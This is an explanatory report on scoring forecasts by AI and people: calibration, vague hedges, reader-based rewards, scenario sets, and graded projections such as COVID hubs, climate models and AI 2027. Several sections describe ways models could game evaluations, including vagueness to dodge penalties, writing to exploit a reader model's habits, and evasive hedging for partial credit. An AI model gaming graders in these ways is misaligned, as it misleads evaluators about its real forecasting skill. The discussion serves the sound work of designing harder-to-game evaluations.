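| Treatment of "likely" | Price falls | No fall | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base rate of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
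| Least favourable reading, from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.535 |
| Most favourable reading, from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.055 |
| Average human reading, 0.655 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.212 |
| For comparison, a stated 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Giving the worst score to any answer the parser can't read rewards a model for always supplying a number. Under the Brier score, where the worst result is 1, even a blind 50% guarantees 0.25. The penalty also mixes formatting failures into the forecasting score. A model that would average 0.114 averages 0.158 if one answer in twenty is unreadable, so the evaluator should publish the failure rate separately. Under the log score, the worst result is minus infinity, so the evaluator would need to set a floor.

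Substituting a base rate for a vague answer is a milder penalty and keeps the score proper. The vague answer then scores the same as reporting the base rate, which is the best report only for a forecaster who believes it. But an overconfident model can score better by being vague. A model that says 0.95 when the real chance is 0.7 would score 0.2725 on average, worse than the 0.25 it would get for a vague answer. Training on these scores could therefore teach a model to be vague wherever its own forecasts are worse than the base rate. The evaluator must also fix the base rate beforehand, which requires a defined event. If the model made up its own claim about "pressure", there is no base rate to use.

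Under the least favourable reading, the evaluator takes "likely" to mean a probability of 0.3 if the price falls and 0.8 if it doesn't. Any exact number between those limits scores at least as well in both cases, so forecasters always have a reason to give one, even if their real belief is a range. It is hard to decide which readings are reasonable. An evaluator who accepts 0.2 as a reading of "likely" makes the forecaster's score worse, so the limits should come from a survey of readers, not from the evaluator's own guess. The rule is also unfair to people who wrote older essays without knowing about it.

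Forecasters who grade themselves may interpret their wording in their own favour. Lehner and colleagues expect them to remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did. To avoid this, the researchers had several readers infer a probability for each event in 14 published political forecasts, and averaged the answers. Other people, who hadn't seen the forecasts, judged whether the events had happened. The three main readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 across 201 events, although one gave an average probability of 0.71 and another 0.62. The researchers left out conditional forecasts, so the study doesn't show how well readers would agree on those.

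Averaging rewards authors for choosing words that readers understand correctly on average, but it barely penalises vagueness. In the table, "likely" scores only 0.002 worse than a stated 0.7. An evaluator could go further and score how well readers can predict outcomes from the text.

Disagreement among readers can serve as a measure of vagueness. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) ask a group of readers how a rule applies to difficult cases. If x̄ is the average answer, with 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for undecided, the disagreement on a case is 4x̄(1 − x̄). Suppose ten readers are asked whether repealing a ban only for raw materials counts as lifting it. If seven say yes and three say no, the disagreement is 0.84. If all ten are undecided, it is 1, because wording that no reader can apply is as ambiguous as wording that splits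 readers evenly.

Adding this measure to the forecast score would reward clear forecasts even if they contained little information. Nobody disagrees about what "the price will stay above $0" means, but it is a useless forecast. Penalising disagreement about probability words would be worse, because it would push forecasters towards "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", the three expressions on which Petridis and colleagues' models agreed almost perfectly. The measure is more useful as a test that a forecast must pass before anyone knows the outcome.

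Dong and colleagues tested their measure on policies rather than forecasts. In the one field where they compared the two, disagreement among readers simulated by a language model correlated with human disagreement. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a text was didn't work on policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were. Dong and colleagues also cite a study by Hall and Paschal in which language models scored prediction-market contracts against a detailed clarity checklist. Given a pair of contracts, only one of which traders later disputed, the scores would identify the disputed one about 75% of the time.

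A checklist can reward vagueness if it ignores missing details. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check whether answers about natural hazards give a hazard, location, timeline and intensity that the evidence supports. These details have weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average leaves out any that the answer doesn't mention. An answer that names the right hazard and gives no other details therefore scores 1, while one that gives all four and gets only the timeline wrong scores 0.9. An evaluator of if-then forecasts should count a missing probability, or any gap in the resolution criteria, as a failure.

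## Scoring a written forecast by what its reader can predict

An evaluator can score a written forecast by giving it to a reader, either a person or a language model, asking the reader for probabilities on fixed questions, and scoring the answers with a proper scoring rule. The evaluator then doesn't have to extract claims from the prose or judge how vague it is, as direct penalties for vagueness require.

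In the earlier case, the real chance of a price fall after a repeal is 0.7 and the base rate is 0.5. The sentence "if the ban ends, the price could face pressure" leaves a reader who knows only the base rate at 0.5, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the text gives a 70% chance of a price below $80, the reader moves to 0.7 and the expected score improves to 0.21. The vague sentence scores worse because it didn't help the reader predict the price, and scoring it this way doesn't require anyone to decide what "pressure" means.

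### Linguistic calibration

The idea comes from *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), which calls a model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader (a person or a model) if the reader's forecasts after reading its text are calibrated. The same text can therefore be calibrated for one reader but not another.

Let x be a question, z the text, y the right answer and f(x, z) the probabilities the reader gives the possible answers after reading the text. The text's reward is the reader's log score for y, ln f(x, z)ᵧ.

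Band and colleagues used this reward to train Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on trivia questions:

1. They turned each question into a request for a paragraph on its topic.
2. Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude 2 merged them into one, with expressions of confidence that reflected how often each claim appeared.
3. They fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs, which taught it to write statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance".
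4. They continued with reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader answered the original question from it, and Llama received the reader's log score as its reward.

One question was what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, and the right answer is a silencer. A version of Llama trained only to be factually correct wrote that he invented the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated version gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. A reader who adopted those numbers would give the right answer a 25% chance, so the model's reward would be ln 0.25 = −1.39. A reader who believed the first version's answer would give the silencer no chance, and the reward would be −9.21, the lowest the training allowed.

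The table compares the two versions. Calibration error here is the average absolute gap between the reader's confidence in the top answer and the share of top answers that were right.

| Test | Accuracy, factual training | Accuracy, calibrated | Calibration error, factual training | Calibration error, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
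| Science exam questions | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Claims in biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

Much of the gap in calibration comes from the set-up. The factual version states no confidence, so the simulated evaluation treats all of that version's answers as 100% certain, which makes its calibration error equal to its error rate. Comparing Llama before and after step 4 is a better test of the reader-based reward. On trivia with the simulated reader, this step cut the calibration error from 0.166 to 0.108 and raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.7%.

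A model could also get a calibration error of zero by always stating its average accuracy, so Band and colleagues checked that the calibrated version used a wide range of confidence levels. They did not evaluate with the log score because readers sometimes gave the right answer zero probability, which makes the score infinitely bad. The Brier score would have avoided that problem.

Step 2 may be important. *SelfReflect* (2025) found that models could not describe the range of answers they considered possible, even after fine-tuning for it, but could do so when shown several of their own answers. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to attach a numerical confidence to each statement as they write, which leaves less for the reader to interpret.

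### Hedging by saying less

An unsure forecaster can also make a broader claim instead of adding "probably". Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat a hedged claim as a set of possible answers. An exact date allows one answer, a year allows 365, and "I don't know" allows all of them.

Their method finds how broad a claim has to be to reach a chosen level of accuracy. They sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and grouped those with the same meaning. They started with the most common answer and added the others in order of similarity. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" was 2020, they would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 was more common than 2019. GPT-4o then wrote a claim to cover each successively larger set of answers.

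The remaining choice is λ, the number of the 100 sampled answers that a claim must cover. Jiang and colleagues tested different values on half of the questions and kept those that satisfied

P(error rate at λ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where ε is the error rate the user will tolerate and α is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. On the other half of the questions, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range for both SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. On SimpleQA it was also close to the guaranteed minimum, so the claims were not much broader than necessary. Simply asking Llama to be less specific worked worse, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

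The small model scored higher on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%, but the grading did not penalise broad answers, so the higher score does not show that the small model knew more. A model trained on the rewritten claims shows the risk in accepting broad answers. It turned "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" into a claim that he was born in 1994 and, at a higher confidence level, into a claim that his birthday was not a typical or common one, which is hard to get wrong but gives a reader almost no information.

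A reader-based score would penalise the loss of detail. Suppose a model is certain of the year and 50% sure of 8 May. If it writes only "1994", a reader who spreads the probability evenly over the year gets a log score of ln(1/365) = −5.90 for the date. If it writes that the date has a 50% chance of being 8 May and is otherwise some other day in 1994, the reader's expected score is −3.64.

The same method could produce price forecasts. If 70 of 100 sampled forecasts for the "ban ends" branch put the price below $80 and 90 put it below $90, the model could claim "below $90" when it needs to cover 90 of them. But the only way to broaden a yes/no answer is to say "yes or no". The guarantee also holds only if new questions resemble those used to choose λ. Splitting a trivia set at random ensures this, but next year's export bans may differ from past ones.

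### Comparing forecasts with and without the text

For an if-then forecast, the evaluator can ask the reader for the probability of the condition and of the outcome in each branch. The reader answers once before seeing the text and once after. When the events resolve, the evaluator scores both sets of answers on the condition and on the branch that occurred, and credits the text with the improvement. If the reader is a model, the two sets should come from separate conversations.

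Suppose the real probabilities are the ones in the running example, 0.2 for a repeal and 0.7 and 0.1 for a price fall in the two branches. Without a text, the reader estimates these probabilities as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The table shows the expected improvement in the Brier score, where positive numbers are better.

| Text | Reader's probabilities | Gain on condition | Gain on realised branch |
|---|---|---|---|
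| "The price could face pressure, depending on policy" | 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "If the ban is lifted, the price will fall; otherwise it probably will not" | 0.4, 0.95, 0.3 | 0 | −0.0285 |
| The same forecast with all three probabilities stated | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.016 |

The second text makes the reader's forecasts worse, because the reader takes "will" to mean near-certainty and "probably will not" to mean a 30% chance. It also leaves out how likely a repeal is. Subtracting the first score does not change the writer's incentives, since the text cannot affect the forecasts the reader made before seeing it.

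There seems to be no published test of this procedure on if-then forecasts. The closest evidence is in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of scoring reviews, summaries and answers against a reference text. One method, GEM, scores a candidate text by how much it raises the log probability a language model gives to the reference. In theory, rewriting the candidate without adding information cannot raise its expected score, but errors in the model's probabilities can break this guarantee.

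Xu and colleagues tried to raise scores with padding, rephrasing and changes of tone, including rewriting firm claims as noncommittal ones. When language models graded the text directly against the reference, these tricks worked in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model. They worked in 7 of 30 against GEM. They never worked against a method that measures how many statements in the right reference the text supports and subtracts how many it supports in an unrelated one. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 tests as a direct grader and none in this method. However, direct graders agreed better with human ratings, and the references were other texts, not outcomes.

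### When the reader already knows

A well-informed reader can make a bad text look good. A reader who already thinks an event has a probability of 0.7 will still forecast 0.7 after reading a phrase as vague as "could face pressure". Comparing the reader's forecasts with and without the text gives such a text no credit. It also gives no credit to an excellent text that tells the reader nothing new, so it measures how useful a text is to a particular reader. To compare writers, an evaluator should use the same reader, with the same background information, for all of them.

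An informed reader can also discount a confident mistake, which keeps the mistake from lowering the writer's score. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew. The human readers seem to have complied, since their calibration error for the flat, factual texts was 0.404, the value that full trust in every text would produce at 59.6% accuracy. It is less clear that a strong model acting as the reader can set aside its own opinion about an export ban. The model must also read the text before the outcome is known, or have training data that ends before then.

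### When readers disagree

Because readers interpret hedges differently, the evaluator can use several readers, but should score each one separately and then average the scores. If p̄ is the readers' average probability and x is the outcome, then

average of (p − x)² = (p̄ − x)² + variance of p.

The variance automatically penalizes wording that readers interpret differently. Suppose three readers take "likely" to mean 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, and the real chance is 0.7. Their averaged forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.2125, barely worse than the 0.21 for a stated 0.7. Scoring the readers separately gives an average of 0.2275.

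Band and colleagues compared human readers' and Claude's ratings of how much confidence each text expressed. For the final model's texts, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.886 with each other but only 0.626 with Claude's, so a simulated reader is an imperfect substitute for people. Even these figures may be too high for ordinary prose, because many of the model's confidence statements were percentages. The researchers also removed five of their fifteen annotators, whose agreement with Claude had dropped sharply. The method has not been tested on forecasts written mostly in words.

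### When the writer learns the reader's habits

A model trained on one reader's scores may learn to write for that reader. Suppose the reader moves only halfway from 0.5 towards any number in the text. A forecaster who believes 0.7 then does best by writing 0.9, which brings the reader to 0.7. Another reader who takes the 0.9 literally has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as a reader who stays at 0.5.

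Random misreading does less harm if the answers are simple. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, had a language model read students' reviews of each other's homework and mark whether each review agreed with a point, disagreed with it or did not address it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, restate the proof that students still do best by answering honestly if the model misreads a review less than half the time, because an honest "correct" is more likely to be read as "correct" than a false "incorrect" is. But the proof assumes that a student either knows the answer or has no information, so it does not cover a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7.

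Training can also exploit errors in how the reader assigns probabilities. For speed, Band and colleagues replaced Claude during reinforcement learning with two smaller models, one to list the possible answers in a paragraph and one to give each a probability. These probabilities might add up to more than 1, so a paragraph that expressed high confidence in three rival answers could earn a high reward whichever was right. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted five times the gap between the total and 1 from the reward. Three answers at 0.9 each would reduce the reward by 5 × 1.7 = 8.5. They also penalised Llama for departing too far from its earlier style.

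The best safeguard is to test the writer on readers it never trained with. Llama passed such a test, with a calibration error of 0.116 when the readers were human and 0.108 when the reader was Claude. *LACIE* (2024) also trained models against a simulated listener and found that they became more truthful on a different set of questions. Neither result shows what a much stronger model would learn under heavier training. Xu and colleagues used only fixed rewrites. They did not test an adversary that searches for new tricks, which they leave to future work.

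### When the questions come after the text

An evaluator who reads the text before choosing the questions can favour that text, even unintentionally. For example, a text might correctly put the chance of a repeal at 0.2 but give the price only a 0.4 chance of falling if the ban ends. With the reader from the table, this text gains 0.04 if the evaluator asks only about the condition, but loses 0.01 if the evaluator asks only about the "ban ends" branch.

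The remedy is to fix the questions and their weights before seeing any text. Band and colleagues started with the question and derived the writing request from it. Wu and Hartline took the grading points from instructors' reviews, so students could not choose what to be graded on. If a student did not address a point, the scoring used the share of homework for which that point was true. Lu and colleagues note that even if the model reads the text badly, a student with no information cannot expect to score higher than by answering "I don't know".

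When an if-then answer omits a branch, leaving the reader's original forecast in place has the same effect. Band and colleagues were harsher in their evaluation. They counted a paragraph with no answer as a wrong answer given with full confidence, which rewards guessing. Fixing the questions beforehand is easy to justify in theory, but nobody appears to have measured how much choosing them afterwards changes the scores.

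## Scoring a set of scenarios

An AI forecaster asked about the next two years of a market may answer with several stories instead of one if-then sentence. A scenario of this kind is a conjunction, which means that it comes true only if every event in it happens. Each added detail makes the story more vivid and, unless the detail is certain, less likely. Suppose a model extends the running example:

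| Event added to the story | Probability, given the events above it | Probability of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| The export ban ends by 30 June | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| The price falls below $80 by 31 December | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| A rival exporter cuts its output | 0.60 | 0.084 |
| The largest buyer signs a long-term contract | 0.50 | 0.042 |
| The government restores the ban in 2028 | 0.30 | 0.013 |

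An evaluator learns little about a forecaster by marking a whole scenario true or false. If a scenario has twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance, on average 18 of them will come true, but the chance that all twenty will is only about 12%. The evaluator learns more by scoring each detail separately, using its probability conditional on the earlier details. As with branches, the evaluator doesn't score a detail that assumes an event that never happened.

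### Scenarios that are not meant as forecasts

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, distinguish forecasts of "what will happen" from projections of "what would happen if" events took a particular course. Many scenarios are projections, which planners use to compare policies or prepare for a bad year. Planners have a reasonable case against scoring these projections for accuracy. A hospital that plans for a disaster with a 2% chance of happening has not made a mistake if it doesn't happen. Officials who act on a frightening projection may also prevent the outcome it described.

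Howerton and colleagues add that the contrast between scenarios with and without a measure is what matters when deciding whether to adopt it. The hub's projections helped US officials decide in 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. Its projections for the Delta variant scored worst of all, but they still showed that cases were likely to surge again.

By this argument, the planner doesn't have to say how likely the assumptions are, but the rest of the scenario should still be judged. "If the ban ends, the price will fall by $20" is a claim that can be wrong, and the contrast between two policies is a causal forecast. The author should also say beforehand whether a scenario is a forecast, since otherwise they can call any failed forecast an exploration afterwards.

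### Scoring the set

An evaluator can score a set of scenarios as a single forecast if no two of them can both come true, if the set includes an explicit "none of these", and if the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model offers these scenarios for 31 December 2028:

| Scenario | Probability | Brier score if it happens (0 to 2) | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ban is in force and no other exporter has one | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.916 |
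| B: the ban is gone and no other exporter has one | 0.30 | 0.70 | −1.204 |
| C: the ban is in force and another exporter has one too | 0.20 | 0.90 | −1.609 |
| None of these | 0.10 | 1.10 | −2.303 |

The Brier scores here use Brier's original scale. If B happens, the score is 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.70. A forecaster who gave each line 25% would score 0.75 whatever happened. If the model's probabilities are right, its expected score on this question is 0.70, only 0.05 better than that forecaster's.

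Scenarios written as stories often break these conditions. If A said only "the ban stays" and C only "another exporter imposes a ban", both could come true. Leaving out "none of these" is a worse problem if the evaluator voids the forecast whenever no scenario fits, because a forecaster could then list a single scenario at 100% and get either a perfect score or no score.

Forecasters who write their own sets can also improve their scores by making the scenarios broad. If the model split scenario A into two equally likely versions, its log score when one of them happened would drop from −0.916 to −1.609, even though its forecast was more specific. To compare forecasters, the evaluator should therefore give everyone the same set or work out what each set implies for the same questions. For example, if the model also states the probability of a price below $80 in each scenario, the evaluator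 can average those probabilities, weighted by the scenario probabilities, and score the result as an ordinary forecast.

### Crediting the closest scenario

When no scenario fits exactly, it is tempting to wait and give credit for the one that came closest. This rewards forecasters for listing more scenarios. Suppose the price is equally likely to end up anywhere between $60 and $100, and the forecaster knows nothing beyond that. With n scenarios spread evenly over the range, the average distance from the real price to the nearest scenario is 40/(4n) dollars:

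| Scenarios listed | Average distance to the closest |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 |
| 4 | $2.50 |
| 20 | $0.50 |

A forecaster who writes twenty scenarios looks twenty times as accurate as one who writes a single scenario, even though both know the same amount. This is a practical problem for AI forecasts because a language model can write twenty scenarios as easily as one. Asking for probabilities over price bands fixed beforehand removes the advantage, because the probabilities must add up to 100% however many scenarios the forecaster writes.

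### How much a condition is worth

Whoever builds a set of scenarios also has to decide which uncertain events to build it around. A condition is useful if learning whether it came true would improve the forecast of the outcome. Under the Brier score, the expected improvement equals what a forecaster loses by ignoring the condition:

P(X) × (1 − P(X)) × (P(Y given X) − P(Y given not X))².

For the export ban this is 0.0576, about a third of the 0.1716 that someone who knew nothing about the ban would expect to score.

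Dramatic conditions are often worth less than they seem. Suppose a war has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the chance of a price fall from 21% to 95%. The war would have a larger effect than the repeal, but because it is so unlikely, it is worth only 0.005, less than a tenth as much as the repeal.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a measure of this kind to look for good questions about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would greatly change that probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given an earlier event in the same chain. These chains are the "conditional trees" of the title. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with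 resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give to extinction if it did or didn't happen.

McCaslin and colleagues measure the value of a question by the expected gain in log score:

P(X) × D(P(Y given X), P(Y)) + P(not X) × D(P(Y given not X), P(Y)),

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). They then divide by the largest value possible, which is the gain from learning the outcome itself. The export ban gets 0.145 out of a possible 0.527, or 27%.

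None of the interview questions came near that. The best, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, averaged 6.3%. Among ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, the best averaged 0.28%. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison beat all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

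The popular questions are a weak comparison group because nobody wrote them to help predict extinction. All the values also rest on the beliefs of eight people, some of which were judgements made in under a minute, and no outcome has yet confirmed that the questions are informative. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking from 2030, as questions begin to resolve, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to.

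Two good conditions may carry the same information, so having both is not always twice as useful as having one. To measure the overlap, McCaslin and colleagues gave the superforecasters combinations of four events, such as "A and B happen, C and D do not", and asked for the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction given that combination. Four yes/no events produce 16 such scenarios, exactly one of which must occur.

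AI systems may be able to propose conditions as well as people can. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes a small contest at a 2023 forecasting conference. Participants judged each other's questions and some from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, without knowing which were the model's. On average, they found the model's questions more informative.

Molly's version of the formula allows inconsistent answers by design, on the grounds that someone who changes their mind while thinking about a condition has learned something. This is risky with a language model. Suppose a model gives a price fall a 35% chance when asked directly, but 22% both with and without some irrelevant event. The event makes no difference to the forecast, yet it scores 6.2% of the maximum, about the same as the best question in the extinction study. An evaluator should therefore calculate the overall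 probability from the two conditional forecasts before applying the formula.

### Pandemic projections

Real conditions rarely match a scenario exactly. If one scenario assumes that 70% of people get vaccinated and another assumes 80%, the real figure may be 76%, so neither scenario has strictly come true. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub faced this problem. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it released 14 rounds of projections for cases, hospital admissions and deaths, from 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining two assumptions about one uncertainty with two about another, and four to nine teams modelled all of them.

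Howerton and colleagues evaluated the assumptions separately from the projections. Reality fell between the high and low assumptions for 14 of the 19 uncertainties they could check. Variants that no scenario had anticipated invalidated the assumptions in seven of the rounds, after an average of 22 weeks.

To test the projections, the researchers discarded every week after an unanticipated variant had become dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to the real figures. When they couldn't tell which of two scenarios was closer, they kept both with equal weight. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

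They then scored the hub's combined projection with the weighted interval score. This score averages the interval score over eleven intervals and adds a penalty for the error of the median.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to a four-week forecast | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
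| The same for the median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |

A relative score below 1 means that the hub did better. The hub clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change, but did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use much newer data for most of the period. Howerton and colleagues describe the coverage of the hub's intervals as near the target. That is generous, since its 95% intervals missed about 20% of outcomes instead of 5%. Single models did worse, with 95% intervals that missed more than half.

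Choosing a scenario by its assumptions avoids most of the closest-match problem, because a projection gets no credit for resembling the outcome. The choice mattered because in 18 of 42 comparisons, the best scores came from scenarios or weeks that did not match real conditions, which suggests that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. With Delta, by contrast, the scenarios allowed for roughly the right transmissibility, but the models still missed the timing and size of the wave.

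Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best-matching scenarios afterwards may still favour the hub over ordinary forecasters, who had to commit to one view of the future. They suggest that modellers could instead rerun their models with corrected assumptions. An evaluator could do the same with a language model by giving the true conditions to a saved copy that has no web access and whose training data ended before the forecast period.

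### Climate projections

Climate scientists can sometimes correct for a wrong assumption without rerunning the model. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. Each depended on an assumed path for forcing, a single measure that combines the effects of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. Even a model with perfect physics would predict the wrong temperature if actual emissions differed from those assumed.

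The researchers therefore compared the warming per unit of forcing in each projection with the warming per unit that actually occurred. They multiplied both by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming, and 14 were consistent after adjusting for differences between projected and actual forcing. The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which predicted about 54% too much warming. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing. If warming is proportional to forcing, correcting for this leaves about 21% too much warming (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). Hausfather and colleagues find the adjusted projection consistent with observations.

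The adjustment can lower a projection's score as well as raise it. On a skill score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, the average was 0.69 both before and after. Hansen's middle scenario rose from 0.48 to 0.79, but a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Several models of that period overestimated how strongly the climate responds and left out every influence except carbon dioxide, two errors that roughly cancelled out.

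The method requires a simple, known relationship between the assumption and the outcome. It failed for Hansen's low scenario, in which forcing stopped growing after 2000, because the oceans respond slowly and temperature no longer tracked forcing. An evaluator could use it on a forecast that a 20% rise in exports will cut the price by $10. If exports rise by only 10% and the price drops by $5, the forecast had the relationship right. An evaluator can't do anything similar with a yes/no condition, such as the repeal of a ban.

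### Branching timelines in WorldFork

Some AI systems now generate the whole set of scenarios themselves. Wen and Gui, in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, describe WorldFork, software that turns a description of an event into a tree of simulated timelines. According to WorldFork's *Runtime Walkthrough*, at each step simulated groups and individuals make decisions, events take place, a supervising model reviews the result, and the software updates a ledger of possible endpoints. Every timeline has a "path mass", its share of the total probability, and the software records how much of the total has not reached any endpoint.

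This unresolved probability resembles "none of these", and the evaluator needs a rule for it. Suppose timelines worth 60% end with a price fall, 20% end without one and 20% remain unresolved. The forecast probability of a price fall could then be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on how the evaluator divides the unresolved part. Ignoring that part gives 0.75. WorldFork's protocol includes a rule for extracting the probability to be scored, and the evaluator has to choose such a rule before the outcome is known.

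Wen and Gui tested the system on 24 past events, with details masked so that the model would be less likely to recognise them.

| Method | Brier score | Log score (sign flipped, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation without branches | 0.282 | 0.725 |
| Simulation with branches | 0.214 | 0.581 |
| Equal blend of branches and a direct forecast | 0.205 | – |

Answering 50% to every yes/no question would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. The simulation did worse than this without branches and moderately better with them. Wen and Gui report in *WorldFork* that branching improved the forecast for 17 of the 24 events. If branching made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.064). They call the results pilot evidence because they tried several comparisons and masking can't completely prevent a model from recognising an event.

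The record of timelines may be more useful than the score. If a forecast fails, an evaluator can use the record to check whether the system misjudged the repeal or the market's reaction to it. But path mass is only as accurate as the probabilities assigned at each fork, and generating a hundred detailed timelines doesn't show that any of them is likely.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed story, written by people, about how AI might progress from 2025 to the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's first year with what happened. They estimated how fast reality was moving along the path the story described, rather than whether the story had come true, which was always very unlikely for one this detailed. They expressed the speed as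 a multiplier, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

Their overall answer for the numerical predictions was about 0.65. The parts varied widely:

- The scenario had AI systems improving from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and the best real score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
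- A company valuation of $500 billion, due in June 2025, was OpenAI's in October.

The result depends on how the evaluator combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by category and got figures from 0.58 to 0.66. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less central. Their reason is sensible, but if they had fixed the weights when they published the scenario, they would have avoided any suspicion that they chose the weights to get a particular answer. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete poses a similar problem. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in their model's central path, but 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. A strict evaluator would use the published graph, since that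 is what readers saw.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the qualitative predictions in prose and judged most to be on pace. They recorded a clear miss on the race between companies. The scenario put the leader three to nine months ahead, and they estimated the real lead at zero to two months. Other verdicts depended on loose wording. One reader pointed out that models "frequently updated to newer versions" could mean daily retraining or a release every few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also noted that some statements were easy to get right because they were already true when published.

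The multiplier is not a proper score, because the scenario assigned no probabilities to its predictions. Hausfather and colleagues adjusted climate projections for forcing, which scientists can estimate separately from temperature, but Lifland and Kokotajlo take their multiplier from the outcomes themselves. Almost any story of steady growth will fit those outcomes better once the evaluator can stretch its timeline.

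The multiplier is more useful for revising a forecast. At 0.65 times the predicted pace, the scenario's rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they move the climb to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Later milestones can test the 0.65 figure. The scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year at a valuation of $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026, with AI speeding up the software side of AI research 1.9 times. If one multiplier describes progress well, all three milestones should arrive about a year late.

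## Hedging for score and how evaluations can prevent it

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who shifts a report from their real belief towards 50% gets a worse expected score. Strategic hedging therefore helps only if something else in the evaluation is improper.

A judge who gives partial credit for evasion gives models a reason to hedge. Suppose a model has to name the country that will lift its export ban first, and it assigns a 40% probability to its best answer. The judge gives 1 point for the right country, nothing for a wrong one and half a point for "it could go either way". Naming a country averages 0.4 points, while evading always gets 0.5. To maximize its score, the model should therefore name a country only when it assigns that answer a probability above 50%.

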